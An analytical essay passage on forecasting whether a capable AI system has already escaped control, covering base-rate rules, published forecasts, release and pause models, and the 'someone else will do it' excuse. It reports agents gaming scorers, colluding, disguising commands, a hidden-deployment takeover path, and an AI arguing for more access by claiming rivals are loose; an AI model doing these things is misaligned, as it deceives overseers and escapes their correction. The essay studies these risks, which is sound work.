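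The number of groups also affects the second factor. If each group with a system independently runs a 1% risk of letting it get loose, the chance that at least one is loose is 2% with two groups and 26% with thirty. Someone who raises the first factor because many groups probably have the system should therefore usually raise the second one too. But if all thirty groups use the same flawed test software and would fail together, the chance stays at 1%.

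Hindsight makes it hard to learn from earlier forecasts. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would match people from how much computing that would take and how fast computing was growing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the assumptions that critics attacked have held up, but the headline date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. A reader who objected to the report in 2020 would most likely have objected to a part that turned out to be right. People also overcorrect after a surprise, as American analysts did over Iraq, and forecasters who missed the AI incidents of 2026 could do the same.

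Finally, the rate may be changing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. If so, any base rate from earlier years understates the risk. Suppose the chance of a full escape is 1% a year today. If that rate stays constant, the chance of at least one escape within three years is 3%. If it doubles every six months, the chance is 2% in the first year but 37% over three. A year of observation could hardly distinguish the two cases, because in both it is almost certain that no escape will happen that year.

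### What zero past cases allow

When something has never happened, the simplest estimate of its frequency is zero, which is plainly too confident. The usual repair is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician who used it to ask whether the sun would rise tomorrow. After S successes in N trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

(S + 1) / (N + 2).

The rule starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

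Suppose AI agents have been capable enough for one year that a full escape was worth watching for, and nobody has seen one. If a trial is a year, N is 1 and the chance of an escape next year is 1/3, or 33%. If a trial is a month, N is 12 and the chance of an escape next month is 1/14. That chance falls slightly with each further month without an escape, and the chance of twelve such months in a row is 13/25. The same evidence therefore gives a 48% chance of an escape within the year instead of 33%.

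The two answers differ because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however long a trial lasts. A forecaster who counts in years starts with a 50% chance of an escape in the first year, while one who counts in months starts with a 50% chance in the first month, which implies a 92% chance in the first year. Twelve months without an escape are too little evidence to make the two answers agree.

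In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil look for an estimate that doesn't depend on the unit. They treat events as arriving at random at some unknown rate, and begin from an assumption about that rate that stays the same whether one measures it per day or per year. After T years with no event, the chance of seeing none in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^(−1).

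After one year without an escape, the formula gives a 50% chance of one in the next year. Laplace's rule approaches the same figure as the years are divided into shorter trials. The formula still includes one imaginary success, because without it the estimated chance of an event that had never happened would always be zero.

The formula's estimate doesn't depend on the units, but it still depends on the starting date. Counting from six years ago, around the time of GPT-3, gives a 14% chance of an escape in the next year, while counting from six months ago gives 67%.

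It also assumes that people would have noticed any escape. If they notice only one escape in three, the same reasoning gives a 75% chance of an escape next year, and a 67% chance that at least one happened unnoticed in the past year. The 67% is not credible, because it comes almost entirely from the imaginary success. The formula would give the same number for a quiet year in 1996, when no program could have escaped.

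Sevilla and Erdil expect their formula to do badly when the record is short and there is reason to think the event should take a long time. The choice of rule matters less with more data, as they illustrate with earthquakes in Chile of magnitude 8 or above. Based on three recent earthquakes, their formula gives a 62% chance of another within seven and a half years, and a monthly Laplace's rule gives 76%. Based on fourteen earthquakes going back to 1906, their formula gives 56% and a yearly Laplace's rule about 60%. For escaped AI systems, there are no past events to count.

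### Starting from comparable cases

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tries to fix the starting point. It estimates the chance that somebody would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. AI research began in earnest in 1956, so Davidson had 64 years without success to count. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is implausibly high.

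Davidson replaces that 50% with a first-trial probability that the forecaster chooses by looking at comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. The forecaster also chooses when to start counting, what a trial is and how quickly failures should lower the estimate. In his preferred version, a first-trial probability of 1/X becomes, after n failures,

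1 / (X + n).

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. For AGI, Davidson treated each year as a trial and favoured an X between 100 and 1,000. An X of 300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

He also tried defining trials by growth in research effort or computing power instead of by years. If each 1% increase in research effort counts as a trial, a year in which the field grows quickly contains many trials, so the chance per year goes up. That raised his estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting increases in computing power raised it to 15%. These definitions partly account for a chance per year that changes over time. Combining all the versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, gave him 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%.

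The same formula shows what quiet years can tell us about a full escape.

| Chance in the first year | Next year's chance after one quiet year | After five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Laplace's rule) | 33% | 14% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.95% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Quiet years lower Laplace's estimate quickly because it started implausibly high, but they barely change the others. Two people who start at 0.1% and 5% are still nearly fifty times apart after one quiet year and about forty times apart after five. The table gives the yearly chance of a new escape, while the three-factor estimate needs the chance that something is loose now, but the two are close if such systems have been around for only about a year. A few quiet years are therefore unlikely to narrow the fiftyfold range in the second factor by much.

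Davidson's method makes people state where their starting figure comes from, which is better than hiding it inside a rule, but it doesn't supply the figure. He calls the choice of reference classes highly subjective and says that different people using the framework would reach different results. The method is also harder to apply to escapes than to AGI, because nobody can point to a year when the trials began and most developers are trying to prevent escapes.

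Davidson's framework deliberately leaves out evidence about how close researchers are to succeeding. In 2023 he added AI's contribution to AI research to Cotra's model, which moved its median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten, even 2043 now feels late.

### Published judgements

Few people have put a number on the claim that a dangerous system is already loose. Most published forecasts are about what AI will soon be able to do. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* found no widely accepted estimate of when AI might cause a catastrophe and no consensus on how likely one is. It also quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, which calls the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous".

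Amodei's is the best known. He worries that, within six to twelve months of September 2026, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He reasons that the Hugging Face agents were already badly misaligned and lacked only the ability to do more harm, and that this ability is now growing faster.

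Amodei runs a company with unreleased models, so he knows more than outsiders about how quickly they are improving. But he gives no probability, and he worries about what a swarm could do if it were as misaligned as the last one. The Korea Times shortened this to a warning that agents "could take over the internet within six months to a year". The swarm also wouldn't need to have escaped, since a botnet can run on planted software while the model that directs it stays on its developer's chips.

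Dario Amodei has made a similar forecast before. The prediction-market question *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates* quotes him telling an interviewer that models might be able to "replicate and survive in the wild" at some point from 2025 to 2028. That forecast also concerned what models would be able to do, and the period it covers has two years left.

Soon after the investigation into the Hugging Face case, Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating models had been caught at six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases mostly involved a single agent editing a test or finding an answer file. In July more than a thousand agents worked together on long projects to fool their scorer, and some gave up their own chances of success to help the group. In about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied, an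 agent appeared to run one command while running another.

"More than halfway" measures how far the behaviour had come, and isn't a probability. In response to readers' questions, Cotra explained that she thinks agents will probably be able, within about six months of August 2026, to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. She finds it plausible that such a deployment could then draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually control its AI development. Until it could stop the company from shutting it down, the deployment would be out of bounds rather than loose. It would also be very hard for outsiders to detect, since it would run on the company's own computers.

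*Risk Spectrum for Undisclosed AGI Development and Deployment* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer Blindfayth, divides undisclosed AGI into six scenarios and assigns each a probability. LessWrong's moderators rejected the post as probably machine-written. It gives 35–40% to a company hiding its AGI, 20–25% to a government treating one as a security asset, and about 5% to a system that emerges without human oversight. Only one of the six scenarios has a time limit, which is five years.

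The post gives no method, and the numbers are hard to interpret. The six ranges add up to between 90% and 115%. If the scenarios exclude one another, a hidden AGI is practically certain. If the scenarios are independent, the midpoints of the ranges give a 69% chance of at least one. If the ranges are shares of a total, they show only which kind of hidden AGI is most likely, not whether there will be one. Blindfayth's reasons, such as the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and the lack of any duty to disclose training runs, support the claim that a project could stay hidden, but they don't give the chance that one exists.

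Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) makes predictions that people can check. It is a variant of AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published earlier that year. In Ånestrand's version, a developer in early 2026 builds the first model that can copy itself across rented computers. About six months later, somebody releases a similar model openly, and people set copies loose, mostly to earn money. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 of them, and governments are hunting them down.

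Ånestrand's guess of a six-month lag between closed and open models was good, since testers have mostly measured four to eight months. The 100,000 loose systems he predicted have not appeared. They can't simply have gone unnoticed, because even if each had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being noticed, independently of the rest, somebody would almost certainly have noticed at least one. The closest match to his money-making agents is one Symantec caught mining cryptocurrency at its victims' expense, but criminals were running it. Ånestrand was about right on diffusion but has to date been far off on looseness, which is also the weakest part of the three-factor estimate.

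### How forecasters have done

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was.

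| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
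| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, but gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

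Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, though only slightly. Todd found that their predictions for the next six months mostly came true within six to eighteen months. If Amodei's forecast stretches in the same way, the ability he worries about would arrive between March 2027 and September 2029.

AI 2027, the boldest scenario, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was at about 65% of the pace they had described. By July they had revised the estimate to about 75%. Progress has still been faster than superforecasters expected.

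Other reviews reach a different conclusion because they count different forecasts. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger grades the public predictions it considers loudest. It had settled five by August, and the only one that had come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so this sample was likely to look overconfident.

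The two approaches can even disagree about a single forecast. The ledger lists Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of software code as a miss, while Fortune (2026) judged it largely true at Anthropic, so the verdict depends on whose code is counted.

Todd's finding is a good reason to expect capable systems sooner than cautious forecasters do. That makes the first factor larger and may bring forward the date when an escape becomes feasible, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one will happen. Most of the forecasts he scored are about test results and revenue, which follow fairly steady trends. Most forecasters correctly expected little change in economic output or employment by now. A system can get loose only if it is capable, someone's security fails, and nobody repairs it in time. Forecasters have no comparable record on the last two conditions.

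AI systems now forecast as well as the best people on ordinary questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an online forecasting contest, for the first time in September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Developers can improve these systems by giving them old data, asking them to predict events that have since happened, and comparing the predictions with the outcomes.

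Developers cannot practice this way on hidden AI systems, because they have no past cases whose answers they know. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill declines on more unusual questions. One example he gives is the conditional forecast, an estimate of how likely one thing is if another happens. The chance that a system is loose if it exists, and the chance that nobody has noticed it if it is loose, are both conditional forecasts.

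## What would follow if the claim were true

People who say that a comparable AI system already exists elsewhere are usually arguing for building one too, publishing the one they have, or giving an AI system they trust more freedom so that it can oppose the others. Even if the claim is true, each action needs a further reason, because the existence of a rival's system doesn't show that building another, publishing one or leaving one unsupervised would make anyone safer. The reason people usually give is that holding back is pointless because someone else will do it anyway.

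### "Someone else will do it anyway"

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", cited here in its Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). In his opening example, a scientist takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover pointed out that the same excuse would cover a hired killer, since someone will always apply for that job too. He still thought the excuse was hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges actions by their consequences. According to Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021), he held that an action that genuinely makes no difference isn't wrong.

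Glover answered that people who use the excuse leave out many of the consequences. A scientist who turns down the job could do useful research that the other applicants might not have done. Refusing on principle makes weapons work a little less respectable, and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Doing work one disapproves of, for complicated reasons, also wears a person down. Glover didn't think these side effects always settle the matter. They might even favour taking the job if the scientist is obscure and has a large family and no other prospects.

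He paid special attention to spirals, in which one person's choice changes what others choose. When some people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. AI companies can start a similar spiral when each speeds up because its rivals are speeding up.

Glover also objected to counting very small harms as zero. He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. A week later, out of scruple, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls, which hold a hundred beans apiece. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit has caused a hundredth of the harm. AI methods spread partly through similarly small contributions. One published training method, or one engineer who changes jobs, may save a rival only a few days, but many such savings together let the rival catch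 up.

Some people would refuse whatever the result. Glover named this position after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admired people who live like this but thought the principle gives too much weight to avoiding personal wrongdoing, which often leaves other people worse off.

### What refusing can still change

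In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) makes the excuse precise by defining the difference someone makes by taking a job as the value of their work minus the value of what their replacement would have done. An aid worker who saves ten lives a week, and whose replacement would have saved nine, makes a difference of one life a week. The same applies to harm, so an engineer at a petrochemical company makes the climate worse only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than with her replacement.

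The subtraction assumes that there is one job and that somebody will fill it. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had made replaceability one of its key ideas, later put less weight on it. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains that skilled jobs often stay empty when somebody turns them down, and that people had used the argument to ignore the direct harm a job does.

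The analogy has a bigger problem for AI, because developers aren't competing for a fixed number of places. A company that builds a system because its rival has one adds to the number of systems instead of replacing the rival's.

A refusal can therefore matter even if it only delays the outcome. Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 implies that restraint by OpenAI would have caused a delay of about six months, and the value of that delay depends on what people would have done with the time.

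A refusal may also make the outcome less likely. In the earlier example of ten independent groups with a 10% chance each, one withdrawal lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 65% to 61%. With three groups, it lowers the chance from 27% to 19%. If the groups would all succeed or fail together, withdrawing does not change that chance.

If capable systems already exist elsewhere, a new one may add less harm. But if each system independently has a 1% chance of getting loose, one more adds about 0.7 percentage points to the risk that at least one does, even when thirty already exist, so the existing systems cancel little of the risk from a new one.

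### Whom withholding a model holds back

The argument for publishing an AI model is that once dangerous rivals have something comparable, keeping the model private handicaps only defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes this argument mathematically. It considers a laboratory that already has a model useful to both attackers and defenders. The laboratory can control access, give selected defenders a head start before releasing the weights, release the weights with safeguards, or release them with almost none.

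If the laboratory controls access, other groups still get an adequate substitute after a random wait, by building, stealing, distilling or buying one. A group with a constant rate λ of finding a substitute still lacks one after t years with probability

e^(−λt).

The chance that a group still lacks a substitute is also the share of the capability that an immediate release would add for that group. Commey's illustrative rates of finding a substitute are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, the attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and the defenders 50%. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it helps the defenders more. But amateur criminals who would never have found a substitute gain the whole capability.

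Commey also considers the case in which a hostile state already has a substitute. Withholding the model then takes nothing away from that state and may deprive defenders of a tool. Releasing the weights with safeguards is better than controlling access if

Δh + Δb − Δm > ρΔI.

Here Δh is the harm that defenders prevent each year by using the model, Δb is its other yearly benefits, Δm is the extra misuse by opportunists, ΔI is the one-time loss from releasing something nobody can recall, and ρ is the discount rate. The state's own capability drops out because it is the same whether or not the model is published. So even if the claim about a state's system is true, whether to publish still depends on whether defenders gain more than opportunists do.

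In Commey's model, the best policy depends on the inputs. Of the 2,048 combinations Commey tried, releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 44%, a head start for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and release with hardly any safeguards in 7%. Controlled access was best about half as often when attackers found substitutes quickly as when they found them slowly (13% against 25%). These shares depend on which inputs Commey chose to try, so they aren't probabilities. With wider input ranges, controlled access was best in 32% of combinations, and with narrower ones in 8%. Nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders wait in practice.

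### A six-month lead and a twelve-month halt

The argument for building faster is that a leader who stops will soon fall behind. This conflates the lag in calendar months with the halt time, which is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. Gan (2026) separates the two in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

They differ because part of the follower's speed comes from the leader, through methods that spread. Let the gap between them be 100 units. Suppose the follower gains 3.4 units a month from its own research, and diffusion closes another 13.3% of whatever gap remains. It starts out covering 16.7 units a month, so its lag is six months. If the leader halts, however, there is less and less left to copy, and the follower slows down. It takes twelve months to draw level. In general, with own research a, gap G and diffusion rate δ, the lag is G / (a + δG) and the halt time is

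ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

Gan took both the six-month lead and the twelve-month pause from an AI Futures Project scenario and chose the model's rates to fit them. The model therefore shows how a six-month lead can allow a year's pause, but isn't evidence that it does. In the full version, where progress accelerates, 81% of the follower's initial speed comes from diffusion. A follower that is also six months behind but keeps pace entirely through its own research catches up in six months, and one with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Estimating how long a halt could last therefore requires knowing how much the developers of open-weight models depend on the leaders, as well as their measured lag of about half a year.

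A leader can also slow down instead of stopping. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead indefinitely if it uses about 0.9% of its computing power to make its systems more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. But staying barely ahead leaves almost no time to respond to a surprise.

The benefit of a pause depends on whether the first country to reach the top level can protect everyone from the other country's systems. If it can, a 12-month pause spent on safety research lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If the follower's development instead stays dangerous until it also reaches that level, the pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%. The starting figures are high because the scenario assumes that unrestrained development by the leader alone has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the difference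 between the two cases is more informative than any of the percentages.

Gan then asks when two countries could agree to pause together. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race or if it cheats and is caught in time, and 3.2 if it cheats and isn't caught in time. Cheating is therefore no better than cooperating if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%. But inspections cost money, and neither country will pay more for them than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. In this example, the agreement works as long as a country that cheats would need at least 6.9 months to catch up.

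Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so this time shrinks from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. The agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving inspection costs would extend that to about 32 months, while doubling them would make the agreement not worth its cost from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so the 19- and 32-month figures are not forecasts.

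If a comparable system already exists elsewhere, the two countries may already be level, and whichever one secretly restarts is immediately ahead. If any lead is decisive, no amount of inspection will deter cheating. The agreement can last about a year if a country needs a 12-month lead to dominate, but it can't start if six months is enough.

### Giving one AI system more freedom

Freeing an AI system from human control to defend against others would make it certain that at least one system is loose, because a defender that nobody can shut down is itself loose. Some people who accept the claim still argue that an AI system with good intentions needs more independence, since others are already loose and will act without permission. But the worried version of the three-factor estimate gave a 3.6% chance that a comparable system is loose and unnoticed, so the danger they want to defend against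 probably doesn't exist.

Defenders do sometimes need fewer restrictions. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, commercial AI models refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands. The company finished the work with GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers and could still switch off. Commey proposes emergency access for identified responders, with isolated workspaces and logs that nobody can secretly alter.

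An attack by an AI system might move too fast for people to approve each response. They could still authorise specific actions in advance, such as cancelling stolen keys or disconnecting a server, and keep the ability to stop the defending AI. That ability matters because AI systems can be wrong about what they are fighting. In Anthropic's tests, models that broke into real companies had discounted the evidence that those companies were real.

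### Speakers who would say it either way

Many people who make the claim also want the action that it supports. Bayes' rule shows how much to learn from hearing it. Let P be the chance that a comparable system exists before anybody speaks, a the chance that the speaker would say so if it were true, and b the chance that they would say so if it were false. The chance after hearing the claim is

Pa / [Pa + (1 − P)b].

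If a and b are equal, the answer is P. For example, if P is 20% and a speaker would make the claim 90% of the time whether or not it was true, the chance stays at 20%. If the speaker would make it 90% of the time when it was true but 60% of the time when it was false, the chance rises to 27%. If they would make it only 10% of the time when it was false, the chance rises to 69%. Ten speakers who would each make the claim equally often whether or not it was true also leave the chance at 20%.

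Sincere fear of a rival's progress can be weak evidence of that progress. Allied scientists sincerely feared a German bomb, but they would have feared one whether or not Germany was close to building it, because a wartime enemy with excellent physicists looked much the same from outside in both cases.

Commey notes that a company selling access to its model profits from restriction even if restriction makes nobody safer, while a company whose open model becomes a standard profits from release. The first company therefore has a reason to say that rivals lack the capability, and the second has a reason to say that they already have it. A government agency that wants money for its own programme likewise has a reason to report a foreign one.

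An AI system might tell its users that other systems are already loose and that it needs more access to stop them. It could produce this claim because the claim is true, because its training data included many stories with that plot, or because greater access would help it finish a task. If it would produce the claim in all three cases, the claim is not evidence that other systems are loose. Details that people can check for themselves, such as a server address or a stolen login, can be evidence regardless of why the system supplied them.

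Citing rivals in a company policy is different from checking on them. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier safety policy set the safeguards required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic changed the policy in February 2026, arguing that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy was last updated on 26 May (Anthropic, 2026).

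Anthropic would benefit from this argument whether or not it was right, so the fact that the company makes it is not evidence that it is right. But the argument concerns rivals that outsiders can see and test, so they can check it themselves, which they couldn't do for a hidden system.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company says it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A rumour of an unreleased system would not be enough to confirm that the risks had changed.

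### If comparable systems do exist

The claim still matters, because one developer's restraint protects people less if others already have comparable systems. In Commey's model, withholding a system hinders a group less the sooner that group can find a substitute. In Gan's model, a leader whose rival has caught up falls behind if it stops at all. Someone with good evidence of a second system should therefore rely less on a unilateral pause.

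Someone who accepts the claim should put more effort into defence. Attackers may not need much money. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, at advertised prices, a very long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Finding and fixing weak software, replacing old login details and watching for unexplained use of computing power would help against a rival's AI system, one outside anyone's control or an ordinary criminal. Unlike building another system, these steps would be useful even if the claim is false.

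Defenders have to put their protection in place before attackers catch up. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to deploy protection and attackers find a substitute in three months. A one-year head start then succeeds only 11% of the time, and an unlimited one does hardly any better. Speeding up repairs would help more than keeping the model secret for longer. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives AI-found software flaws, checks them and passes them to the people who defend government systems and critical infrastructure. It had begun taking reports, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly the flaws were being fixed.
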